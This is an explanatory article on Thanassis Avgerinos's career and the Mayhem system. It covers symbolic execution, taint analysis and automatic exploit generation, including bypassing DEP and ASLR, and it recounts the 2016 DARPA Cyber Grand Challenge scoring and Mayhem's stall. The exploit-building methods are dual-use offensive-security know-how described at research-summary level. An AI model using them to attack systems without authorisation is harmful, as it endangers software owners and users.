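# Thanassis Avgerinos on autonomous cyber reasoning systems, from Mayhem to language models

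## Thanassis Avgerinos's career and the ideas behind Mayhem

Thanassis Avgerinos is an assistant professor of informatics at the University of Athens who builds software that looks for security flaws in other software. He co-founded the company ForAllSecure and helped create Mayhem, the system that won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the contest between cyber reasoning systems, which are machines that find, prove and patch software flaws with no human involved.

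Mayhem came out of a research group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and several people contributed its ideas. David Brumley, who led the group, dates its earliest work to 2003 in an undated history he wrote for ForAllSecure. Avgerinos arrived in 2009. Much of the group's work during his time there relied on turning a question about a program, such as whether an attacker can make it do a particular thing, into a formula that other software can solve.

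### From Athens to Pittsburgh and back

Avgerinos studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from 2004 to 2009. His diploma thesis was on automatic refactoring, in which one program tidies another program's code without changing what it does. He and his adviser, Kostis Sagonas, published two papers on refactoring programs written in Erlang, including *Cleaning up Erlang Code is a Dirty Job but Somebody's Gotta Do It*. In September 2009 he moved to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate under Brumley, which he finished in June 2014. These dates come from his older home page, which also lists nine papers from his doctoral years, all co-written with Brumley.

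By 2011 the group's bug-finding system needed a name, and Avgerinos and a fellow student, Alex Rebert, chose Mayhem. "We wanted a name for a system that 'breaks' programs," Avgerinos told Mastilak (2021) in *The Story of Mayhem*, a post on the company's blog. The paper introducing the system appeared in 2012 and won a Test of Time award ten years later.

Accounts differ on when the research became a company. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem* (2025) gives the founding year as 2012. Avgerinos lists his own work at ForAllSecure from July 2014, and wrote around then that he had recently finished his PhD and started the company with Brumley and Rebert. The company may have existed on paper for two years before the founders worked at it full time, but this is a guess.

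ForAllSecure raised $38 million over three rounds, including $21 million in March 2022, and later renamed itself Mayhem Security. On November 4, 2025, Bugcrowd, a firm that organizes outside hackers to test its customers' systems, announced that it had bought the company. Bugcrowd (2025) presented the purchase as a step towards "humans-in-the-loop, AI-powered security testing", whereas DARPA's contest had barred human intervention.

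Avgerinos was by then teaching in Athens. *OverHAuL* (Chousos, 2025), a July 2025 bachelor's thesis on using language models to prepare C libraries for automated testing, already lists him as supervisor and assistant professor. In *Thesis Requirements*, a page for prospective students, he says he is "extremely interested" in combining language models with symbolic tools, which reason with exact logic. He suggests using this combination to build engines that generate exploits, write patches or sort bug reports. The page also proposes a slide-deck reshaper and an automatically generated chess engine, so it reads more like a list of project options for students than a research program.

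Avgerinos has rarely stated his opinions publicly. "I prefer doing over talking, practice over theory," he writes on his current page. Apart from his web pages and a few remarks on the company's blog, his views appear mostly in co-authored papers, where outsiders cannot tell who wrote which sentence. His main text as sole author is his doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* (Avgerinos, 2014). In it he argues that people now depend on software for their money, their work and even their social contacts, that a single flaw can do irreparable damage, and that checking for critical flaws therefore has to become systematic. Most of the public case for Mayhem comes from his co-founder Brumley, whose opinions Avgerinos may not share.

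### Bugs, exploits and binaries

A bug is a mistake in a program. Many bugs are just annoying, such as a menu that opens in the wrong place. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is an input that uses a vulnerability to gain control of the program or extract secret data. It can be as ordinary as a file, a web request or a line of typed text. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw.

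Developers need to tell vulnerabilities from other bugs because they cannot fix everything at once. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2014) counted more than 103,000 open bugs in the database of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, as of January 2013, and 7,597 for the Firefox browser. They asked which bugs developers should fix first and which ones an attacker could exploit. The counts leave out bugs that nobody has reported yet, and an attack on one of those is called a zero-day exploit.

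People write programs as source code, which a trained reader can follow. A tool called a compiler usually translates the source into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. For most commercial software, customers receive only the binary.

The simplest automatic way to look for bugs is fuzzing, which means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is fast (Brumley speaks of hundreds of tests per second) and has found thousands of real bugs, but it is bad at finding bugs that only rare inputs trigger. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a backdoor in a program's login check, which random testing may never find because it opens only under very specific conditions.

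### The 2010 survey

Security researchers already had two techniques for looking more closely at what a program does with its input. In the slides for a conference talk in May 2010, Schwartz and colleagues boiled each one down to a question. For dynamic taint analysis it was "What values are derived from user input?" For forward symbolic execution it was "What input will make execution reach this line of code?" (The slides also explain the very long title of the paper behind the talk: the authors were trying to overflow the title field on the conference's submission server.)

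In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley wrote about two existing techniques. They complained that earlier work had shown what the techniques could achieve but left out the exact algorithms, so each new team rediscovered the same limitations and tricks.

They addressed this by defining a small programming language called SIMPIL. A SIMPIL program can only take input, set a variable, read or write memory, jump to another line (always, or only if some condition holds) and check that something is true, but this is enough to express languages as different as Java and assembly code. For every kind of statement, they wrote a rule that specifies exactly how it affects memory, the variables and which line runs next. Computer scientists call such a set of rules an operational semantics.

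Both analyses are small changes to the same rules. Taint analysis also marks each value as tainted or untainted. In symbolic execution, a value can be an unknown instead of a number, and the machine keeps a running list of the conditions the unknowns must meet.

### Following the attacker's data

One of the survey's examples has three lines. The first reads a number from the user and doubles it, the second adds 5, and the third jumps to the resulting address. If the user types 20, the program computes 40, then 45, and is about to jump to address 45. The input is tainted, so 40 and 45 are tainted too. The analysis stops the program before it jumps, because many exploits take control by supplying the address of the next instruction.

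The hard part is deciding which operations pass the mark on. Suppose the program uses the number as a position in a table, fetches the entry there and jumps to the address it contains. The number came from the user but the entry did not, so the jump looks safe if only the entry's own mark counts. Yet an attacker who can choose any number can send the program to any address stored in memory. Schwartz and colleagues call this failure to mark the entry undertainting, and it causes a system meant to detect attacks to miss one.

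The obvious fix, tainting every value the program fetches using a tainted number, causes false alarms in tcpdump, a widely used tool for displaying network traffic. Tcpdump legitimately uses the first byte of each packet to pick the right printing routine from a table, so nearly every run raises an alarm under the stricter rule. This problem is called overtainting. The paper offers no setting that suits all programs, and the accompanying slides list the problem as a research challenge.

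Smaller problems can make the analysis mark too much or too little as the attacker's. Programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, often clear a storage slot by combining its value with itself in a way that always yields zero. A naive analysis marks that zero as the attacker's if the old value was. A program may also set y to 1 only if the input is 1. The input then determines y's value, although no data passes from the input to y. An analysis of a single run cannot detect this link because it doesn't cover the path the program did not take.

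When an attacker overwrites a function's return address, the usual policy correctly raises an alarm, but only once the program tries to jump to that address. By then, the program may have changed files or sent data over the network.

### Solving for the input

Taint analysis traces where an input went. Symbolic execution works out which input to send.

Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number x, computes 3x + 1 and fails if the result is 22. Only one of the 2³² possible values causes the failure, so a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding it. Trying every value at 500 tests per second would take about 99 days.

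Symbolic execution runs the same program with x left as an unknown, so the first step produces the expression 3x + 1. At the test, the run splits into one branch where 3x + 1 = 22 and the program fails, and another where 3x + 1 ≠ 22 and it continues. The conditions collected along a branch make up its path formula. The last step uses a solver, software that finds values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist. Given 3x + 1 = 22, it returns x = 7.

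Longer paths add more conditions. The slides show a function that should return a number's absolute value, but a deliberate error makes it flip the sign of one positive number, 305,419,896, as well as negative numbers. An input reaches the faulty line only if it satisfies two conditions, x ≥ 0 and x = 305,419,896, so the answer can be read almost directly from the formula.

These formulas have to use the same arithmetic as the processor. In the survey's version of the first example, the program doubles the input, adds 1, and fails if subtracting 5 from the result leaves 14. School algebra gives 9, and according to the survey only one input triggers the failure. But 32-bit arithmetic on a real processor starts again from zero when it passes its largest value, so 2,147,483,657 also works, because doubling it gives 18, just as doubling 9 does. (With 3x + 1 there is no second answer, because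 3 is odd.) A solver that models the processor's arithmetic can find both inputs.

Symbolic execution runs into trouble with programs of realistic size because every branch can double the number of paths. Three branches in a row give eight paths and thirty give more than a billion, each with its own formula. Loops are worse. Schwartz and colleagues describe one that continues as long as 3ⁿ + 4ⁿ = 5ⁿ, where n comes from the input and grows by one on each pass. The only positive whole number that satisfies the equation is 2, but symbolic execution doesn't take this into account and keeps unrolling the loop until it reaches a preset limit.

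The formulas can also grow very large. If a program replaces a variable with the sum of itself and itself three times in a row, the result is a sum of eight copies of the original unknown. Giving each intermediate result its own name prevents this growth. Solving the formulas is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Schwartz and colleagues reviewed the available remedies, including limiting search depth, choosing paths at random, and following one ordinary run and then reversing its decisions one at a time. All of these help, but according to the slides, the number of formulas still grows exponentially in the worst case.

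The survey became a common introduction to the field. Avgerinos describes it on his current page as an "intro to key techniques" with more than 1,000 citations. Course notes from the University of Maryland, *Dynamic taint analysis*, cover it together with the 2012 Mayhem paper, and it was still on a course reading list in *Paper Reading* (2022). Sharma, in *A Critical Review of Dynamic Taint Analysis and Forward Symbolic Execution*, judged it a good survey of the existing methods. It suits teaching because it describes the pitfalls and gives rules that a student can turn into working code almost one by one.

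SIMPIL is meant for explanation, however, and real machine code is more complicated. On an x86 processor, an instruction that adds two numbers also sets six status flags, and a later jump may depend on any of them. BAP, the group's binary analysis platform, translates machine code into a simpler language that spells out all such side effects, then analyzes the translation. In *BAP* (2011), Brumley, Jager and colleagues reported that the core of their symbolic executor took only 250 lines because of this design, and that they routinely solved formulas covering hundreds of thousands of machine instructions.

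## How a program can find a bug and prove it exploitable

Symbolic execution can produce an input that triggers a bug, but many bugs are useless to an attacker. Suppose a program copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer (a block of memory reserved for data). Compilers usually round such a buffer up to 16 bytes, so the extra two bytes land in unused space and do no harm. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) gave this example in *AEG* to show that source code alone is not enough to determine whether a bug is exploitable, because that also depends on how the compiled program arranges its memory.

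The AEG (automatic exploit generation) system starts from a program's source code, searches for bugs and tries to build a working exploit for each one without human help.

### Two conditions for an exploit

AEG treats an exploit as an input, ε, that satisfies two conditions at once:

Πbug(ε) ∧ Πexploit(ε) = true

The symbol ∧ means "and". Πbug is the path formula for a run that breaks a safety rule, for example by writing past the end of a buffer. Πexploit describes what the attacker wants to happen next. In the experiments, the attacker's instructions had to sit intact in memory, and the processor's instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, had to point to them. An attacker can redirect the pointer because programs store return addresses next to ordinary data, where an overlong input can overwrite them.

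An input that satisfies only Πbug may just crash the program. If the solver finds an input that satisfies both formulas, that input is an exploit by construction. If the solver finds none, AEG moves on to the next bug.

In one test, AEG took less than a second to find a bug in iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings, and confirm an exploit for it. AEG first found from the source code that an argument longer than 32 bytes overflows a buffer. It then ran the compiled program with such an argument and recorded where the buffer and the return address were in memory. It used those addresses to build Πexploit, solved both formulas together and ran the program again to check that the attack worked.

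Most of the difficulty is finding the right path. When a loop copies an input of up to 42 characters, symbolic execution creates a separate path for each possible length, although only long inputs overflow the buffer. AEG can require the input to have the maximum length from the start, which leaves one path. Such a precondition rules out no exploits as long as they all satisfy it. Avgerinos and colleagues also allowed stricter preconditions, which speed up the search but may miss exploits. AEG also keeps following a path after finding a harmless mistake, because a programmer who miscounts once may well do so again.

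They tested 14 open-source programs and produced 16 exploits, in just under two minutes each on average. KLEE, the symbolic executor they built on, found only one of the bugs by itself. Ten exploits needed no hints from the user. For five others, the user had to supply part of the input (such as the "@" in an email address), and for one, a complete web request.

Two of the exploits used previously unknown flaws, in the programs expect and htget. Exploiting either flaw requires control over environment variables, the settings a user's session passes to a program, and the researchers admitted that most such attacks "are not terribly exciting". They picked the 14 programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results are weak evidence of how often AEG would succeed on software chosen at random.

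### Adapting exploits to defenses

AEG included no method for bypassing two defenses that operating systems already had. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running instructions in memory that the program can write to, so code that an attacker supplies as input does not run. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves parts of a program to unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to redirect execution. Schwartz (2011) explained that these defenses are appealing because they slow programs only slightly and give some protection even to programs with serious flaws. But ASLR as deployed left some code at fixed addresses.

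Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) showed in *Q* that an attacker could build working exploits from that leftover code. Attackers already knew how to get around DEP by chaining short pieces of code that the program had loaded, but ASLR hid the large libraries that supplied most of the pieces. Their system, Q, takes an exploit that works on an undefended computer and rebuilds it from the code still at fixed addresses. It did this for nine real exploits of Linux and Windows programs. According to the group's 2014 article in *Communications of the ACM*, 20 kilobytes of fixed code is enough for most programs. Q doesn't look for bugs, so someone has to supply the original exploit.

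### How Mayhem works on binaries

Mayhem removed AEG's need for source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system divides the work between two processes. A native runner executes the program directly on the processor and tracks the input with taint analysis. When the runner reaches a branch or jump that depends on the input, it pauses and sends the instructions to a symbolic engine. The engine translates them with BAP, works out which branches are possible and selects one for the runner to take.

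This division saves time because most instructions never touch the input. In 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of instructions didn't, and running those natively made Mayhem about eight times faster. When the input can influence where a jump goes, the engine adds the exploit condition to the path formula and calls the solver, much as AEG does.

Earlier symbolic executors explored a program's paths either offline or online. Offline tools restart the program for each path, which is slow for a web server that executes millions of instructions before it accepts a connection. Online tools copy the program's state at each branch and keep all the copies in memory, which is fast until memory runs out. In a test on echo, a small command that prints its arguments, covering every path took about 1,400 seconds offline and 25 seconds online.

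Mayhem's hybrid execution starts online. When memory reaches a set limit, Mayhem stops making copies and saves checkpoints of about 30 kilobytes each to disk. A checkpoint contains the path formula but not the program's memory. To resume, Mayhem solves the formula for one input that follows the path, runs the program natively on that input up to the point where it stopped, and continues from the saved formula. This repeats the program's native execution but not the slower symbolic analysis. Cha and colleagues measured speedups of 2 to 10 times over offline execution.

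The other new part of Mayhem handles memory addresses that depend on input. A program that converts text to lower case often looks up each character in a table. If the character is unknown, so is the address of the table entry. Mayhem's first version picked one possible address. But that choice also fixes the character, and the exploit may need a different one. Allowing for every address in memory would make the formulas too hard to solve.

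The final version narrows the range of addresses a read could reach and puts only that range into the formula. For writes, and for reads with very large ranges, it still picks a single address. It also simplifies tables that follow a pattern. For example, the 256-entry lower-case table can be described by three rules, which add 32 to the codes for capital letters and leave the codes below and above them unchanged.

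Mayhem produced exploits for 29 vulnerabilities, one in each of 22 Linux and seven Windows programs. Two of the vulnerabilities were previously undocumented. The fastest exploit took about two seconds and the slowest almost four hours. Without the memory model, Mayhem could not exploit 12 of the programs (about 40%), including all seven on Windows, even after several hours.

For ten of the 29, however, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program. It then only had to prove that a known bug was exploitable, which is easier than finding the bug as well. For six programs, they also withheld parts of the crashing input from Mayhem. In most of these tests, removing one more character could make Mayhem run out of time. Mayhem did not try to defeat DEP or ASLR. The researchers suggested passing its exploits to Q for that purpose, but did not test this.

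### Path explosion and veritesting

Checkpoints help a tool handle many paths but don't reduce their number. Thirty independent branches produce 1.07 billion paths, which would take 12 days to check at a thousand paths per second. With ten more branches, it would take about 35 years. Researchers call this growth "path explosion."

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a seven-line program that counts the letter B in a 100-character input and fails if there are exactly 75. The program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and only one in several million reaches the bug. Four symbolic executors, including Mayhem, failed to find the bug within an hour. Veritesting, the paper's new technique, found it in 47 seconds.

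Veritesting merges paths instead of following each one separately. At the first character, ordinary symbolic execution splits into one path where the counter goes up and another where it does not. Veritesting keeps both outcomes in a single expression:

c₁ = ite(first character = B, c₀ + 1, c₀)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the counter before and after the test, and ite ("if-then-else") gives the first value if the condition holds and the second otherwise. After 100 characters, one formula contains 100 such choices, and the solver looks for a combination that brings the counter to 75. Thirty independent branches likewise become one formula with 30 choices.

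Path merging already existed, but it fails when a program calls the operating system or jumps to an address it has just computed. Veritesting merges the paths through the code between such points and returns to following paths individually when it reaches one of these points.

This makes the solver's work harder, because it may still have to work through a huge number of combinations inside the merged formula. The solver's share of the running time rose from 19% to 63%, and timeouts rose from 1.2% to 6.4%. Even so, veritesting helped on average. In a test of 1,023 Linux programs, with 30 minutes for each, it found 148 bugs, compared with 76 without it, although it missed 13 of those 76. It reached more code in 446 programs and less in 206. The solver took up 73% of the time in the programs where the amount of code reached fell most, compared with 30% where it rose most.

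Avgerinos built his dissertation around trade-offs like this one. He described veritesting as a trade between "formula expressivity and number of program states", meaning that a tool can solve many simple formulas or a few complicated ones. His earlier systems involve similar trade-offs. A strict precondition shortens the search but may exclude exploits, and Mayhem's memory model helps it find more exploits but makes the formulas harder to solve. The 206 programs that did worse with veritesting suggest that no single setting suits all software.

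### What the Debian experiments counted

In June 2012 the group fuzzed the 1,168 programs in one standard folder of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for about 13 minutes. This produced 756 crashes from 52 distinct bugs. The researchers judged five of the bugs exploitable, and Mayhem built exploits for four, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because of one condition in the formula that turned out to be unnecessary. Once the researchers removed that condition, Mayhem built the exploit in less than five seconds.

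A much larger experiment used MergePoint, a version of Mayhem with veritesting, on 33,248 Debian programs. Each run lasted less than 15 minutes, and the whole experiment took 18 months of processor time. Avgerinos and colleagues reported these results:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 million | Crashes |
| 11,687 | Distinct bugs, in 4,379 programs |
| 224 | Bugs that let input overwrite the instruction pointer |
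| 152 | Bugs with a confirmed working exploit |
| 1,043 | Crashes reported to Debian |
| 162 | Bugs fixed by the time of the paper |

The researchers told bugs apart by the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash, which is approximate because one flaw can cause crashes through several chains. The reported number of fixes later grew to 202 in Avgerinos's dissertation and 229 in *Technical Perspective* (2016), a commentary on the veritesting paper.

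ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* gives a different figure for the project, 1,200 crashes. This comes from a June 2013 message to Debian's developers titled "1.2K Crashes in Debian", which the veritesting paper cites for its 1,043 reported crashes. The 1,200 figure therefore counts crash reports, not exploits or all the bugs found.

Two more figures, over 14,000 unique flaws and about 250 new ones, appear in neither of the group's 2014 papers. The 14,000 figure is probably a later count of distinct bugs, since the *Communications* article already gives more than 13,000, over 150 of them exploitable. The 250 figure is close to both the 224 bugs that reached the instruction pointer and the 229 fixes, but the papers do not show whether it refers to either.

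### Uses for attackers and defenders

In the *Communications* article, Avgerinos and colleagues presented exploit generation mainly as a way for developers to decide what to fix first. The Debian results support this use, since only about one bug in 77 had a confirmed exploit. Because Mayhem works on binaries, people can also check software without seeing its source code. The 2011 AEG paper also suggested that defenders could feed generated exploits into tools that create filters against similar attacks.

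Attackers can use the same methods. In 2011 the group wrote that its work "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers", because even untrained people might now find new flaws. Two previously unknown flaws in environment variables are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The 2014 article was more cautious. It called exploits "a new type of ammunition" for governments, but added that the tools could not yet produce weapons-grade exploits for any program at will. As of February 2013, they could typically handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but bugs deep inside Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader were out of reach. Mayhem had still found new flaws in several media and network programs that attackers could realistically target. According to the article, careful defenders should take automated attacks into account, and better methods for proving programs safe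 would probably also improve exploit generation, since both rely on the same techniques.

### When the search finds nothing

A working exploit proves that a bug is dangerous, at least on the setup where it ran, but a failed search does not prove that a program is safe. Avgerinos and colleagues called their tools "sound but incomplete", meaning that the exploits the tools report are real but the tools miss others, such as one of the five exploitable bugs in the 2012 Debian test. Better engineering can reduce such misses but not eliminate them, because Rice's theorem, a result in logic, rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program.

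In the larger Debian experiment, 9,517 of the 33,248 programs never reached a branch that depended on the test input. MergePoint had barely tested them, so finding no bugs in them is very weak evidence that they have none.

The tools also cover only some kinds of flaw. AEG and the 2012 version of Mayhem built exploits for buffer overflows on the stack, where programs keep return addresses, and for format-string bugs, where a program treats input as formatting instructions. They did not handle overflows in the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, or use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has released. Timing attacks on encryption fall outside AEG's definition because they exploit how long a program takes to run and don't have to break any safety rule.

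Some security researchers doubted that this approach would ever be practical. The 2014 paper responded that in eight years the techniques had gone from analyzing only a single call to a programming interface to handling whole programs. Sean Heelan had used a similar method in his 2009 master's thesis, but in *PhD Thesis* he wrote that although the approach works in some cases where protections are limited, its limitations stop it from being "a reasonable path to real-world automatic exploit generation". For his doctorate he used a different method to work on heap overflows in language interpreters.

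## How Mayhem won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

An exploit generator only has to produce a working attack, but a machine in the Cyber Grand Challenge also had to repair the flawed program and keep it running while six other machines attacked it. According to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a cyber reasoning system received an unfamiliar binary that contained a vulnerability. It had to return a replacement binary without the flaw and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that shows the referee the flaw is real.

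More than 100 teams registered, and seven reached the final after a qualifying event in which their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. According to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the final lasted almost ten hours, in front of 5,000 people in Las Vegas. The machines had no outside connection. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast with three members of the winning team, Vamosi explains that a robotic arm carried discs of game data out of the sealed area for scoring.

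The game ran for 96 rounds of about five minutes each. The organizers rotated 82 programs, called services, through the game, usually 15 at a time. All ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system DARPA created for the contest. DECREE had no way to store files, and programs could make only seven kinds of request to it, known as system calls. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members considered this simplicity "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible".

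### The scoring rules

In the qualifying event, any input that crashed a program counted as a proof of vulnerability. In the final, an attack had to simulate either taking control of the program or stealing data. For the first, it had to crash the program with agreed values in the instruction pointer and one other register (a small storage slot in the processor). For the second, it had to leak four bytes from a secret page of memory.

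Each machine received a score for each service in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the service still worked and how much a patch had slowed it down or increased its memory use. The first 5% of extra time or memory did not lower the score. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited, so exploiting two of them gave about 1.33.

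A machine that did nothing had full availability because the original program kept running, and an evaluation of 1 because it attacked nobody. It earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points if nobody exploited the service and 100 if somebody did. A perfect machine kept the service safe and working and exploited all six rivals, earning 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points.

Patching took a service offline for a round, during which it scored zero and rivals could download the new binary to look for weaknesses. Suppose a machine has no attack of its own for a service. If a rival is exploiting that service every round, a flawless patch loses 100 points during the downtime and gains 100 in each later round, so the machine comes out ahead from the second protected round. If nobody is attacking, the patch loses 200 points and gains nothing.

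The seven machines together proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services, and most of those flaws were stack overflows. Price and colleagues concluded that a machine would have scored more by patching only in response to an attack.

### Combining a fuzzer with symbolic execution

For the contest, ForAllSecure paired Mayhem's symbolic engine with a fuzzer named Murphy. The two tools shared test cases through a database and selected inputs by how much of the program's code each input reached. Brumley, quoted in Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016), said the pairing improved both tools because the fuzzer was quick and the symbolic engine could reach deeper paths.

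Suppose a service requires an exact four-byte code and then mishandles long messages. The symbolic engine can solve for the code and pass the resulting input to the fuzzer, which keeps the code, varies the rest and soon produces a message that is too long.

In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reported that fuzzing found 67% of the team's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. He cautioned that these figures reflect only which technique made the final discovery. The symbolic engine had often led the fuzzer to the right part of the program first.

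Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues (2018) described the contest version in *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System*. Zhang, Cao and colleagues give a count by service in *Hacking Without Humans*, their student slides on that article. Symbolic execution and fuzzing each crashed 62 of the 82 services, including 57 that both crashed, for a total of 67. On these figures, adding either method to the other gained only five services. But if the two methods were already sharing test cases when the team made this count, the figures don't show how many services either could have crashed alone.

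A fuzzer's results also depend on its starting inputs, or seeds, which are usually valid files that it alters at random. In *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (2014), Rebert, Cha, Avgerinos and four colleagues studied how to pick seeds from a large collection to find the most bugs. One method is to find the smallest set of files that together reach all the code the whole collection reaches. If file A reaches blocks 1, 2 and 3 of a program, B reaches 3 and 4, and C reaches 1 and 2, then A and B are enough. Variants favor files that are small or quick to process.

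Rebert and colleagues compared six seed selection algorithms, using more than 650 days of processor time, and found 240 bugs in eight programs. Choosing a good algorithm could greatly increase the number of bugs found. The selection strategy in Peach, a widely used fuzzer, sometimes did no better than picking seeds at random.

### From crashes to attacks and patches

According to Zhang and colleagues, Mayhem turned crashes into proofs of vulnerability in two ways. The black-box method altered the crashing input, recorded how the crash changed and inferred which parts of the input controlled it. The white-box method executed the crashing path symbolically and added the conditions for an exploit, much as AEG had done.

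Some services required the user to send back a random number or solve a simple math problem. No fixed input could pass these checks, so Mayhem built attacks that contained a small solver and computed the right reply during the exchange.

Mayhem defended a service by adding checks to its binary. Each check tested a condition that holds when the program runs correctly and fails when someone exploits it. If the condition failed, the program shut down before the attack could succeed. The slides list two techniques for adding these checks, full-function rewriting and injection multipatching. Judging by their names, the first replaced an entire function and the second inserted several patches into existing code.

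Brumley distinguished patches that hardened the whole program with general defenses, such as address randomization, from patches that added safety checks around a particular bug. The general defenses did not depend on Mayhem finding a bug. Mayhem built several candidate patches, replayed its test cases on each one and compared how well they preserved the program's speed and behavior.

The organizers wanted machines to fix specific flaws, and they penalized extra time and memory partly to discourage general hardening. But many services were so small that even a modest patch increased their resource use by a large percentage, so the organizers padded each service with an unused PDF file and a pointless calculation. Teams could remove the padding and use the freed resources for general defenses. As a result, many replacement binaries used fewer resources than the originals.

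### When to patch

"Really the optimal strategy is seeing one round into the future," Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi. Mayhem had to estimate from clues how likely a rival was to attack. If it found a bug within seconds of starting its analysis, a patch made sense because rivals would probably find the bug too. The game also reported crashes in each machine's own services, but a crash did not prove that a rival had a working exploit.

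The team expected some rivals to patch after every crash, so Mayhem also sent inputs that crashed a service but could not exploit it. A rival that patched in response would lose a round unnecessarily.

The early rounds show how many points a machine could lose by patching. In round 2, Mayhem, Mechanical Phish and one other machine were the first to prove a flaw in the same service, according to Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, an archive of the contest. Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's machine, replaced nine other services in that round and scored 850 points, while Mayhem replaced none and scored 2,631. Mayhem patched the flawed service two rounds later.

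Mechanical Phish recovered some of its losses, and by round 6 it was scoring 2,982 to Mayhem's 2,556. Mayhem then pulled ahead again, and in round 9 it was the only machine to prove a flaw in a service that nobody had exploited before. It scored 3,099, the highest score of that round.

### The result and the stall

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. The table splits the scores at round 38, when Mayhem's performance changed, and includes an independent estimate of the score for a machine that did nothing.

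| Machine | Rounds 0–37 | Rounds 38–95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 110,327 | 159,715 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 101,498 | 160,538 | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | 98,400 | 160,100 | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 101,477 | 152,975 | 254,452 |

Mayhem stopped submitting attacks and patches partway through the game. Estimates of how long this lasted range from about the last 30 rounds to about half the contest, according to Defense One. The scores fit the longer estimate better, since from about round 38 Mayhem scored at or near what a machine would earn by doing nothing. Its lead over Xandra shrank by only 823 points in the last 58 rounds, and Xandra was the only machine to outscore it in that period.

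The team noticed the problem when Mayhem sent no network traffic. It normally sent something every round, if only to confuse its rivals. The machine was still drawing plenty of power, so it was doing some work. The team asked to reboot it, but DARPA refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said an audit had found no fault in the hardware or the game's framework, and that "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail". The team members were convinced they had lost, so they handed out the T-shirts they had brought.

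The team never established the cause. Tyler Nighswander, a member, suspected a growing backlog, perhaps made worse by a failing disk. He recalled hearing from officials that Mayhem was submitting work for rounds that had already ended. His teammate Ned Williamson pointed out that they had never tested Mayhem in such a long game. DARPA had offered practice sessions, but Shellphish wrote that these generally lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds.

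Mayhem submitted one more patch in the final round. It finished that round with 1,800 points, 100 fewer than doing nothing would have earned.

### Third place for doing nothing

A machine that did nothing would have scored an estimated 258,500 points, more than five of the seven finalists and enough for third place and $750,000. Mayhem scored about 4.5% more than that, but less than half of the 568,800 points available to a perfect machine. The estimate for doing nothing comes from an analysis of DARPA's published data by someone who had worked briefly on an entry for the contest. It is based on 100 points per service for each round in which any machine exploited that service, and 200 points otherwise.

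The analyst gave two caveats. The calculation relies on the organizers' scores for each round, which the analyst could not fully audit. It may also miss attacks that a machine launched only after every rival had patched the flaw. Such attacks would have failed against everyone in the contest but worked against a machine that never patched, so the true do-nothing score could be lower.

The analyst nevertheless defended the game's design, because general protections already existed and the contest was meant to encourage machines that understood a flaw well enough to both prove and fix it. On this view, the high score for doing nothing reflects how hard the task was and how incomplete the machines were.

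However, the design made patching less useful. In the qualifying event, the organizers tested every replacement binary against their own attacks, and doing nothing scored zero. In the final, they relied on the competitors to supply the attacks. Price and colleagues acknowledged that using the organizers' attacks again might have given teams more reason to defend their services and better demonstrated the machines' patching.

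The ranking also doesn't show which machine was best at hacking. Shellphish reported that Mechanical Phish carried out more successful exploits than any other machine and had the fewest of its own services exploited, but lost points through its strategy. Mayhem's long stall makes the comparison harder, because Mayhem could not add to its exploits while it was down.

### Rubeus's decoy flaws

Rubeus, a machine built by the defense contractor Raytheon, planted fake flaws in its own patched services. Each was a simple buffer overflow that needed only 12 bytes of input to reach the return address. A rival that analyzed the binary on its own hardware could easily exploit the flaw. On the contest's scoring machines, the program recognized the processor from its identification codes and avoided the flaw, so the attack failed.

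Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, described how this could protect a service that was still vulnerable. A rival would exploit the real flaw until Rubeus released a version with a decoy, then switch to the decoy and stop scoring.

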